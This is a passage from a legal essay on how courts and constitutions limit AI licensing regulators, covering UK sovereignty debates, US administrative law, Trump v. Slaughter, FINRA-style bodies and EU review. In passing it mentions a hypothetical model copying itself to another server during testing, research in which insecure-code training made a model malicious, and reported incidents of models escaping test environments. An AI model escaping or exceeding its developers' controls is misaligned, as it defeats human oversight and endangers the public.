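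Hart set out the case for such limits in steps. Dicey had accepted that Parliament could abolish itself. If it can do that and give all its powers to the Manchester Corporation, perhaps it can give away only some of them, or share them with another body. For example, a statute might fix a minimum wage for engineers and allow changes only with the consent of the Engineers' Union, which would protect the wage about as well as a ban on repeal. Hart noted that each step would win less agreement than the one before. He thought existing law did not settle such cases, and would not until a court ruled on them.

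The constitutional lawyer H. W. R. Wade was more certain, arguing in a 1955 article quoted in LawTeacher's *Parliamentary Sovereignty Lecture* that no statute can alter the rule that courts obey statutes, because that rule is "itself the source of the authority of statute". His opponent Ivor Jennings held that Parliament's power to change the law includes the power to change how it makes law. Jennings could cite *Trethowan* (1932), in which the Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australia, stopped New South Wales from abolishing its upper house without the referendum that an earlier state act required. But a British statute required the state's legislature to follow such procedures, and no higher statute binds the Parliament in London in this way.

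Loveland (2022), in *The Right Honourable Boris Johnson MP v The Prime Minister*, invented a statute and a Supreme Court judgment to work out how entrenchment might succeed. The imaginary act keeps the UK out of the European Union unless 400 members of the House of Commons vote for repeal and a referendum then approves it, with a turnout of three quarters of registered voters and 55 per cent of votes in favour. Certain people, including the leader of the opposition and any group of twenty MPs, may sue directly in the Supreme Court, which can halt a repeal bill before it becomes law. In the fictional judgment, the court enforces the act against a later Parliament. No real British court has decided the point, but the draft is a useful model because it provides for standing, jurisdiction and remedies, which a bare clause against repeal would leave open.

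### *Jackson* and *Miller*

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, came close to the question in *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005). The Parliament Act 1911 lets the House of Commons pass most bills without the upper house's consent. Originally, the Lords had to have rejected a bill in three successive sessions over at least two years. In 1949 the Commons used this procedure to shorten the wait to two sessions and one year, and in 2004 it used the shorter version to ban most hunting with dogs. Supporters of hunting argued that the Commons could not use a power granted in 1911 to enlarge that power, and that both later acts were therefore void.

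All nine judges rejected the claim. British courts have no power to declare an act of Parliament invalid, but Lord Bingham reasoned that the judges could hear the case because they were deciding whether the 1949 text was an act at all, a question of law that Parliament could not settle for itself. He held that the 1911 act had created a second way of making primary legislation. Parliament can therefore change its own lawmaking procedure, and courts can decide whether the new procedure produces valid acts. But the 1911 act made legislation easier to pass, so the case did not settle whether Parliament can make legislation harder for its successors to pass. Lord Bingham added that a clause forbidding amendment of the 1911 act could not have bound a later Parliament.

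The judges disagreed about one exception, which bars the Commons from using the procedure to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years. Lord Bingham thought the Commons could first use the procedure to delete the exception and then use it to extend Parliament's life. Lord Nicholls thought the exception implicitly ruled out this two-step route as well, and Lords Hope and Carswell agreed with him, according to a summary by the UK Parliament's library. Anyone drafting a referendum requirement for an AI statute should state that the requirement also applies to its own repeal, so that its survival does not depend on whether judges would imply this.

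Some of the judges also made remarks that were not necessary to the decision and do not bind later courts. Lord Steyn said judges had created the supremacy of Parliament and might have to qualify it if Parliament tried to abolish judicial review. Baroness Hale thought courts might reject an attempt to put government action affecting individual rights beyond all judicial scrutiny. If they are right, courts might refuse to apply an act that barred all judicial review of an AI licensing body.

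Ekins, in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom*, disagrees. He argues that the statutes on which Lord Steyn and Lord Hope relied, such as those on devolution and human rights, do not reduce Parliament's legal power, and that an act can be unconstitutional and still valid. Hart's theory suggests that the matter would be settled if judges refused to apply such an act and other officials went along with them, because the rule of recognition would then have changed, or at least become clearer. Hart wrote of courts in this position that "all that succeeds is success". Lord Hope reasoned similarly about the 1949 act. He did not think a court could ignore the fact that both main parties had used it and Parliament had treated the results as valid.

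The two *Miller* cases tested the powers of ministers. The introduction to Lady Hale's Sultan Azlan Shah Law Lecture records that in 2017 a majority of the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not begin withdrawal from the European Union on its own authority. Withdrawal would change domestic law, which ministers cannot do with the prerogative, the powers the Crown holds without a statute. In the same judgment, the court declined to enforce the Sewel convention. Ekins still sees one legal use for the convention, which is that judges can presume Parliament did not mean to legislate on devolved matters without Scottish consent, unless the act shows otherwise.

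The 2019 case arose when Boris Johnson advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament (end its session) for about five weeks shortly before the planned withdrawal. Rycroft (2022) cites this as an example of politicians defying accepted norms in a system that relies on their self-restraint. The Supreme Court treated it as a question of law. It held that the power to prorogue does not extend to stopping Parliament, without reasonable justification, from doing its work, and that the government had offered none. The prorogation was void, and Parliament sat again the next day. In Hart's terms, the court had found a disability. It punished no one and did not have to decide whether Johnson had broken a convention.

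Neither case put a legal limit on Parliament. A minister who used prerogative powers to restrict AI companies might therefore face legal limits that no statute mentions, but Parliament could remove those limits with a clearly worded act.

### Courts or elected politicians

Theorists also disagree about who should have the last word on constitutional limits. Legal constitutionalists such as Ronald Dworkin and Trevor Allan believe that the law contains principles of political morality and that judges must interpret statutes in light of those principles. Dworkin denied that judges are free to make new law when no rule clearly covers a case. He observed that even in the hardest cases, lawyers argue that existing law requires the judge to decide for their client. In a reply published after his death and discussed in *Criteria of Validity*, Hart accepted that a legal system's tests of validity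 can include moral values, as they may in the United States. He still thought that judges make law when existing law allows more than one answer.

Political constitutionalists would rather trust elections and parliamentary votes than courts. The British lawyer J. A. G. Griffith argued in *The Political Constitution* (1979) that decisions about rights are political, and that people whom voters can remove should make them. Waldron and Richard Bellamy stress that societies disagree deeply about rights, and think an elected legislature has more legitimacy and competence to settle the disagreement. They mainly oppose strong judicial review, in which judges strike down statutes. They do not object to the UK's Human Rights Act 1998, which lets courts declare a statute incompatible with human rights but leaves it in force.

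The dispute matters less to an AI licensing body than to the legislature that creates it. As Dyzenhaus notes, both camps agree that courts may keep officials within the powers a statute gives them. Waldron could accept a ruling that the body may not refuse a licence because of unemployment, which is not among the three grounds listed, but he would object if a judge struck down the licensing statute for restricting free expression.

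Dyzenhaus thinks this point of agreement undermines the political constitutionalists' position, as well as Hart's and Kelsen's. All of them see the basic constitution as rules about who may make law and by what procedure, and they have trouble explaining where those rules get their authority. They tend to look for it outside the law, in the people, in official practice or in a presupposed norm. But judges who review an agency's decision apply principles of administrative law, such as the requirement of a fair hearing, as well as the words of the statute. Dyzenhaus concludes that rules granting power bring such principles with them, and that the law's authority comes from justifications within the legal order. This puts him close to Dworkin and Allan. He also complains that legal philosophers and constitutional theorists have mostly failed to engage with each other.

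A political constitutionalist can reply that Parliament could exclude a fair hearing with clear enough words. If so, the principle is only what courts assume when Parliament is silent.

### A ban on secret licensing criteria

Suppose a constitution bars public authorities from refusing licences on secret criteria. The country's AI licensing body announces that it will refuse to license any model that gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon, but it classifies the score at which a model fails its test for this. It refuses one company a licence on this basis. The president argues that "criteria" means the grounds for refusal and not the pass mark, and that developers would train their models to stay just under a published score. The highest court disagrees and sets the refusal aside. The president then tells the licensing body to keep using the secret score.

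Hart would begin with the word "criteria". A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Similarly, the constitutional ban would plainly cover a secret list of grounds, but it is less clear whether it covers a secret pass mark. The court has to decide the unclear case, and its decision settles the law as long as officials accept its authority to make it. The president may have had the better argument about what "criteria" means and still be legally wrong to ignore the ruling.

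The answer changes if the president claims that the executive has the final say on constitutional questions about security, and many officials agree. Officials would then disagree about the rule of recognition itself, and Hart would say that the law has no settled answer until one side's claim is accepted. Moss, who defends Hart, is more hopeful because he treats such disagreement as uncertainty that the rule of recognition can help officials resolve.

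Kelsen would ask whom the constitution authorises to decide. If it authorises the court, the ruling is valid even if the judges misread the word, and the licensing body has no authority to keep using the score. He would probably also blame the drafters for leaving "secret" and "criteria" undefined.

Dworkin and Allan would look for the principle that justifies the ban. If the principle is that the state must not stop someone's business for reasons she has no chance to contest, a secret pass mark violates it about as much as a secret ground does. On their view, the ban had a correct meaning before the court ruled, and the judges could have got it wrong. Grant's *Unconstitutional Interpretation* discusses British judges accused of disobeying statutes while claiming to interpret them. The president could make a similar accusation, but it would be hard to sustain when the court's reading fits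 the ordinary meaning of the word.

Griffith, Waldron and Bellamy offer the president limited help, since their arguments favour an elected legislature over a court and give no special authority to a president acting alone. The legislature could pass an act stating whether a pass mark counts as a criterion. If the court struck that act down, the three theorists would fault the constitution for letting judges overrule elected representatives on a question about which people reasonably disagree. Until the legislature acts, the theorists could treat the ruling as ordinary supervision of an agency.

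Dyzenhaus's approach might make the word "criteria" less important. A court could hold that an agency that refuses a licence owes the applicant an explanation she can contest, whatever the constitutional ban covers. This would allow a compromise that the other approaches suggest less readily, such as showing the score to the company's lawyers if they agree to keep it secret.

If the licensing body's staff follow the court, they will disclose the score or stop using it. If they repeatedly follow the president instead, and judges eventually treat his reading as final, Hart would have to say that the constitution now permits secret pass marks, even though nobody has amended it. Dworkin could still say that the officials and judges had all made the same mistake about the law.

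## How courts hold an AI licensing agency to its limits

Legal theorists who disagree about whether judges should overrule legislatures still accept that judges may keep an agency within the limits set by its statute. American courts mostly do this under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which allows people harmed by a federal agency's decision to ask a judge to set it aside.

Suppose Congress creates an AI licensing body that must decide each application within 60 days and can refuse a licence only for the three risks in the earlier example: help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over the model. A company applies on 7 January 2027, and the 8 March deadline passes without an answer. On 7 April, day 90, the licensing body refuses the licence in a one-page letter that gives "the public interest" as its only reason.

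### From the missed deadline to the court's order

From 9 March the company could have sued over the silence, because the APA lets a court compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this power to specific steps that the law requires, such as deciding an application. A judge usually cannot tell the agency what to decide.

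Lateness alone probably does not make the refusal invalid. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Labor Department missed a 120-day deadline for ruling on misspent grant money, and the Supreme Court let it recover the money anyway because Congress had not said what should happen if the deadline passed. Congress can specify a consequence, as it did in the Clean Water Act, under which a state that fails to act within a year on certain requests for certification loses its power to object. An AI statute could treat silence after 60 days as approval, but an understaffed licensing body might then approve a dangerous model by accident. It would be safer to treat silence as a refusal that the company can challenge at once.

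The letter of 7 April gives the company a stronger case. The company clearly has standing, because a court order could undo the refusal that harmed it. The refusal is also final agency action under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), because the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. A phone call in which an official warned that the application "looked difficult" would not qualify, so a regulator that succeeds through informal pressure may never have to defend its actions in court. If the statute requires an internal appeal, the company has to complete it before suing.

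The judge then compares the letter with the statute. Under the APA, courts must set aside agency action that exceeds statutory authority, violates the Constitution, skips a required procedure, lacks adequate evidence where the law requires a formal record, or is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The company's best claim is that the agency exceeded its statutory authority, because the public interest is not on Congress's list.

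Government lawyers would probably reply that the phrase was shorthand for loss of control. That explanation would come too late, because courts since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) have judged an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. The letter is also arbitrary under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which bars agencies from basing decisions on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider.

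The company could also claim, without relying on the APA, that the refusal was ultra vires (beyond the agency's powers), but it would gain little by doing so. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and limited it to cases where an agency defies a specific statutory prohibition and the challenger has no other adequate way to get into court. Ultra vires claims matter more when the president makes the decision personally, because the president is not an "agency" under the APA. Challengers can also bring constitutional claims, though judges usually avoid deciding them if the statute settles the case.

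If the company wins, the court will set aside the refusal but, as in the FAA case, will probably leave the new decision to the agency. A ruling in December would come eleven months after the application, by which time the company may have a newer model to sell. An emergency order suspending the refusal would not help much, because the company would still have no licence. The court could, however, set a deadline for the new decision.

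People who think the licensing body is too lenient have a harder time challenging it in court than developers who think it is too strict. In the *Texas* case, which concerned a licence to store nuclear waste, the Court turned away both the state and a local landowner because neither had become a party to the agency's proceeding. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts also presume that they may not review an agency's decision not to punish a violation. Congress could make such challenges easier by giving safety groups or state governments a right to take part in licensing proceedings, although each would still have to show its own injury to sue in federal court.

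### How much authority the statute gives

The three grounds can be ambiguous in practice. If a model copied itself to another server during a test but shut down when its developers told it to, the parties could disagree about whether this was "loss of human control". For forty years courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so a judge must now decide independently what the phrase means. As Mark and Scher explain, the agency's view can still persuade the judge if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

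Courts still defer to agencies on some questions. The Supreme Court recognised in *Loper Bright* that Congress can give an agency discretion, for instance by authorising it to define "loss of human control" in regulations. A court would then check that the definition stays within the bounds Congress set and that the agency reasoned properly. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court wrote that a court reviewing an agency's predictions at the frontiers of science should generally be "at its most deferential". An AI licensing agency would therefore get more leeway in predicting how likely a particular model is to evade control than in interpreting its statute, where it would have to persuade the judge.

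The major questions doctrine limits agencies that stretch an old statute to cover a new problem. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authorisation from Congress to make power companies shift from coal to other sources of electricity. The phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act was not clear enough to authorise a change of such economic and political importance.

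Mark and Scher have no doubt that a licensing scheme for AI models would raise a major question, and point to more than $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2024. They also consider whether a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first and allocate scarce materials. President Biden invoked the act in his executive order on AI, but no court ever tested the order. Mark and Scher conclude that the act is a poor basis for keeping a product off the market because its purpose is to secure supplies for national defence. They add that model weights are hardly scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them.

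Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) is a useful overview of the litigation risks. Its publisher, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, introduced it cautiously, as a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise.

A dedicated licensing statute would answer most of the major questions objection. Congress would not have to list every measure the agency might take, but Mark and Scher think the statute must make clear that the agency may take measures such as restricting open-weight releases, in which a developer lets anyone download a model. The company in the example could still use the doctrine to make a second argument. If a power to block models in "the public interest" covered unemployment, copyright and political bias, it would be far larger than the power Congress granted, and a court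 would not read such a broad power into a statute that lists three risks.

Congress could, however, have written "the public interest" into the statute. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its lawmaking power, but the test is easy to pass. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Courts have upheld even a power to set "fair and equitable" prices, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the licensing of broadcasters in the "public interest". The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935. The doctrine therefore does little to limit the power Congress may give an AI agency, and the agency's limits depend mostly on how narrowly Congress writes the statute.

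The procedure for making regulations also limits an agency, which must normally publish a draft, take comments and answer them before it can change its safety tests. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a draft can take up to 90 days, the comment period 30 to 60 days (sometimes 180), and review of the final rule up to 90 more. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies requires a separate approval, and the steps they list for it take 208 days before a final review of up to 60 days. They urge Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this process.

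Speed matters when models change every few months, but the exemptions would remove comments that let developers and critics point out errors, along with agency replies that a court can review. The law already lets agencies skip the comment period for "good cause". A federal appeals court accepted this justification for rules that let officials revoke the certificates of pilots who were security risks, even though the agencies issued them in 2003, well over a year after the September 11 attacks. Congress could allow similar emergency rules for AI and make them expire unless the agency completes the ordinary procedure.

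### Licences to publish

The First Amendment may impose stricter limits on an AI licensing agency than on an agency that certifies aircraft, because some of what the AI agency licenses may be speech. Mark and Scher examine the parts of a model separately to see which ones the amendment protects. Training algorithms are probably protected, because people write them and discuss them with each other. Weights probably are not, because they are instructions to a machine. Text that someone produces with a model is probably that person's own speech.

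The main precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who would have needed an arms-export licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal court ruled that his source code was speech. An appeals court later ruled for him too, but neither decision binds other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. How courts would treat model weights is especially uncertain. A developer would argue that a language model's function is to produce language, so regulating the function also regulates expression.

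If the amendment does apply, a licensing scheme is an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that such a scheme needs: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. The licensing body in the example lacks the first two. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969) the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a civil rights leader for marching without a permit, because officials could refuse one whenever they thought the public welfare or convenience required it. "The public interest" is no more precise, so it can be definite enough for Congress to delegate power to an agency and still be too vague a standard for licensing speech.

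A court would apply a looser test to a licensing scheme that does not depend on what a model communicates, asking only whether the scheme is substantially related to an important government interest. Even so, in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court expected a content-neutral permit scheme to have standards that a judge could apply.

Requiring a model to refuse to give instructions for making a biological weapon looks content-based, unlike testing whether it tries to escape its developers' control. The government would therefore have to show that the refusal requirement is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and Mark and Scher think it could. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the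 United States. Mark and Scher expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control, because some judges may find the latter risk too speculative.

Developers have a more subtle objection, based on the side effects of training. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code also made it malicious in unrelated conversations. If training has such wide effects, a test that targets one danger could change what a model says about everything else, including politics. Better methods might reduce these effects, but until then a court would have to decide how much unintended censorship the First Amendment permits.

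Secrecy orders for AI research would be much harder to defend than licences for models. A government that forbids a scientist to publish imposes a classic prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The only test of that rule against the First Amendment came in 1979, when a trial judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, and no higher court ruled on it.

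In September 2025, Mark and Scher doubted that the government could meet this standard for AI, since no AI system had yet demonstrated comparable destructive power. By August 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, could point to incidents in which models had escaped their developers' test environments. Such incidents strengthen the case for licensing, but the government would still have to show what harm a particular paper would cause before suppressing it.

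### Fair hearings and the agency's own rules

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. (Mark and Scher discuss the Fourteenth, which applies the same requirement to the states.) A company must first show that it has liberty or property at stake. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a lecturer whose one-year contract had expired had no right to a hearing because he hoped for renewal but had no legal claim to it. An AI company that already holds a licence has a strong claim. An applicant's claim is weaker, but it improves if the statute requires the licensing body to grant a licence unless one of the three risks is present.

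Courts then decide how much procedure is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. *Bell v. Burson* (1971) required Georgia to give an uninsured driver a hearing before suspending his licence after an accident. An AI company could also usually expect a hearing before losing its licence. In an emergency the hearing can come afterwards, as it did when Chicago seized spoiled food. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow immediate suspension of a dangerous model, but only on evidence of an impending emergency. Congress could make licences expire after a fixed period, so that companies do not acquire an indefinite entitlement to them.

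A developer that is treated worse than its competitors might also bring an equal protection claim. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, but asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue. Mark and Scher doubt that many AI companies could win such a claim, since a regulator can usually point to some relevant difference between two models.

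The agency's own regulations may offer more protection than the Constitution. In the 1954 case that gave the *Accardi* doctrine its name, regulations left certain deportation decisions to the judgement of an immigration board. Joseph Accardi alleged that the attorney general had decided the result in advance by circulating a list of people he wanted deported. The Supreme Court held that the attorney general could not dictate the board's decision while those regulations stood. If an AI licensing body's regulations gave a technical panel the first decision on every application, its director could not order the panel to fail a particular company.

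Under *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), however, an agency may relax a procedural rule that exists mainly for its own convenience, unless doing so causes someone substantial harm. The director could also propose to abolish the panel, but that would take time and the director would have to give reasons publicly.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* left of agency independence

Congress has often tried to keep regulators out of politics by letting the president remove them only for specified misconduct. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended this protection for most regulatory agencies. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025 because keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, although the statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".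 The Court held by six votes to three that this restriction was unconstitutional, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who exercise it. It classed three of the FTC's activities as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies, and suing in federal court. An AI licensing body would do at least the first two, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will, even if Congress legislated otherwise.

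In dissent, Justice Sotomayor argued that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and that the majority had upset more than a century of practice. She also asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the country's distinct tradition of independent central banking. Congress cannot use this exception by putting AI licensing inside the Federal Reserve. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the Court said that Congress may not give the bank new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

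In *Slaughter*, the Court distinguished executive power from powers of an "investigative and informative nature", so Congress might still be able to protect from removal the head of an institute that tests models and publishes the results but cannot block a release. The Court also declined to decide whether judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court may keep their protection. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service* (2026) likewise treats the independence of agency adjudicators as an open question. A separate tribunal for licence appeals might therefore keep some independence, but drafters of a statute could not count on it.

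The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could also use procedural tools, such as Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would give the minority a veto but make the commission slower. Two members could keep a safe model off the market if granting a licence required four votes, or let a dangerous one through if refusing a licence did. A president could also dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty, but the remaining three would still be one vote short, so the commission could not act.

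Congress should also say what happens if a court strikes down part of the statute. The Court noted in *Slaughter* that when a law protecting agency leaders from being fired by the president is invalid, it has usually struck down that protection and left the rest of the agency intact. If Congress trusts only an independent body to license AI, it could therefore end up giving that power to the president. It could prevent this with a clause ending the licensing power if the protection is struck down.

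A president who can dismiss the commissioners still cannot add a fourth ground for refusal. If he fires them for approving a model and their replacements refuse it in "the public interest", the company has the same case it had on 7 April. The greater danger is that commissioners who fear for their jobs will refuse a model on weak evidence and cite loss of control. Courts defer most to that kind of judgement, and a company would often struggle to prove the real motive.

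### A private regulator modelled on FINRA

One response to *Slaughter* is to put the regulator outside the government. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit corporation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar standards body for AI on 14 July 2026, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another version of the idea.

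*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed plan. Every developer of a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to join the organisation, and a charge on computing providers would fund it. The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. Because only the board could remove its members, it would have the independence from the president that agencies lost in *Slaughter*.

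In a brief to the D.C. Circuit in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law firm and policy group, argued that this is unconstitutional because FINRA is a government agency in all but name. Congress requires FINRA to enforce federal law, the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules, and FINRA can end a broker's career. The foundation argued that people who exercise such power must be officers of the United States. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint senior officers with the Senate's consent, and junior officers to be appointed by the president, a department head or a court. FINRA's hearing officers are not appointed in any of these ways, although they closely resemble the SEC judges whom the Supreme Court classed as officers in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018).

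The brief warns that Congress could otherwise replace the FTC with a "Federal Trade Corporation" that licenses every business in the country and answers to no elected official. Morgan (2026) applies this argument to AI in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* and concludes that "the presidency can't be privatized".

The most direct reply is that such a body is private, so the Appointments Clause does not apply to it. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, said this about the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which writes and enforces safety and doping rules for racing. The court used a test from a case about the passenger railway Amtrak. Under that test, a corporation is part of the government if Congress created it to serve public objectives and the government has permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. A self-selecting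 AI board of the kind Thomas wants would probably count as private. The foundation can answer that some courts look at more than who appoints the board, and that FINRA's dependence on the SEC would then weigh against treating FINRA as private.

*Between Contract and Command* (2026), a law review article, offers another defence by stressing that FINRA's authority over its members comes partly from contract. This defence helps an AI regulator less, because developers would have to join under Thomas's plan.

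Calling the body private also raises another objection, because the government may not give a private organisation unsupervised power over other people. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers, in agreement with their workers, set labour standards for their smaller competitors. Four years later it accepted a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission decided. In 2025 it upheld a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund, because the company's proposals could not take effect without an agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Under these cases, a private AI body could draft safety rules as long as a federal agency approved them.

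Enforcement powers are less secure. The Fifth Circuit ruled it unconstitutional for the horseracing authority to issue subpoenas, search premises and levy fines without the FTC's permission. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because the FTC could review sanctions and write rules that restricted the authority's investigations. Both sides asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and the petitions were pending in September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

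Thomas anticipates much of this. In his plan, the supervising agency must approve every rule, can enforce the rules itself, and handles major violations, while the private body examines developers and imposes lighter sanctions. This would probably satisfy the Sixth Circuit but might not satisfy the Fifth, which objected to private enforcement without agency permission, not just to the size of the penalties. The Cato Institute proposes a stricter division, in which private bodies test and audit models while a federal agency makes or promptly reviews every decision to punish a developer or block a release. That division is safer in court because no private body would make the final decision on whether a company may sell its product.

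Designs that are legally safer give the regulator less independence. Courts accept a private regulator only if it is subordinate to a federal agency, and after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss that agency's leaders. A private board could still hire expert staff, write tests and publish results that would embarrass a supervisor who ignored them, but it could not license a model over the supervisor's objection. In the example, the company would also have to take its complaint to the private board and then to the supervising agency before going to a judge.

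### Review in the European Union

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose model. The European Commission supervises these models after release and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

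A provider can challenge a binding Commission decision in the EU's General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists four grounds, which overlap with those in the APA: lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of EU law, and misuse of powers. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model for a reason outside the AI Act, the company could argue lack of competence or breach of EU law. Misuse of powers covers an official who cites a permitted reason to achieve a forbidden purpose, but applicants rarely prove it.

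A company that received the decision on 7 April 2027 would have to sue by 17 June, which is two months plus a standard ten days for distance. The general limit for suing a US agency is six years, although many licensing statutes set a much shorter one. Suing does not suspend the Commission's decision, so a company that wants to keep its model on the market in the meantime must ask for an interim order and show that it urgently needs one.

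EU judges decide for themselves what the law means, as American judges do after *Loper Bright*, but give the Commission more leeway on complex technical assessments. They still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. They have more power over fines, which the AI Act lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase. When a court annuls a withdrawal order, by contrast, the Commission decides what to do next.

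Outsiders face an even higher barrier than in the United States. Someone to whom a decision is not addressed must usually show that it concerns her directly and individually. Since the *Plaumann* case of 1963, the Court has read "individually" to mean that the decision singles her out almost as if it were addressed to her. A citizen who fears a model that millions of people use would fail this test. If the Commission does nothing, a provider waiting for a decision can call on it to act and sue if it gets no answer within two months, but a member of the public generally cannot force the Commission to open a case.

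## Tests of limits on US executive power over AI models in 2026

Congress had still not created an AI licensing body in 2026, but officials used existing statutes to restrict what Anthropic could sell and to whom. In March the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain, and Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts, which reached opposite results. In June, ten days after President Trump signed an order that seemed to rule out licensing, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use the company's newest models.

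### The licensing clause in the June order

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a threshold that officials set through classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Participating developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners.

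The last clause of section 3 of the executive order begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" and lists mandatory licensing, preclearance and permitting requirements for new AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as its power to license models, but the clause takes away no power that a statute already gives it. The words "in this section" confine the clause to the voluntary framework, and "construed to authorize" makes it a rule for interpreting that framework. A ban would have needed different words, such as "no agency shall require a licence". The law firm Alston & Bird read the clause more broadly in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), as "expressly disclaiming any authority" to create such requirements. Section 5 removes most of the remaining doubt in favour of the narrower reading, because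 it preserves the authority that the law grants to any department or its head.

Even a ban would have given developers little to rely on in court, because Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party" against the government. Presidents routinely add this disclaimer, and courts generally respect it. A developer could still sue under a statute or the Constitution. The president could also make an exception for one company by signing another order.

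### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its Fable and Mythos models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence to export or transfer the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. US export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even when it happens inside the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling both models.

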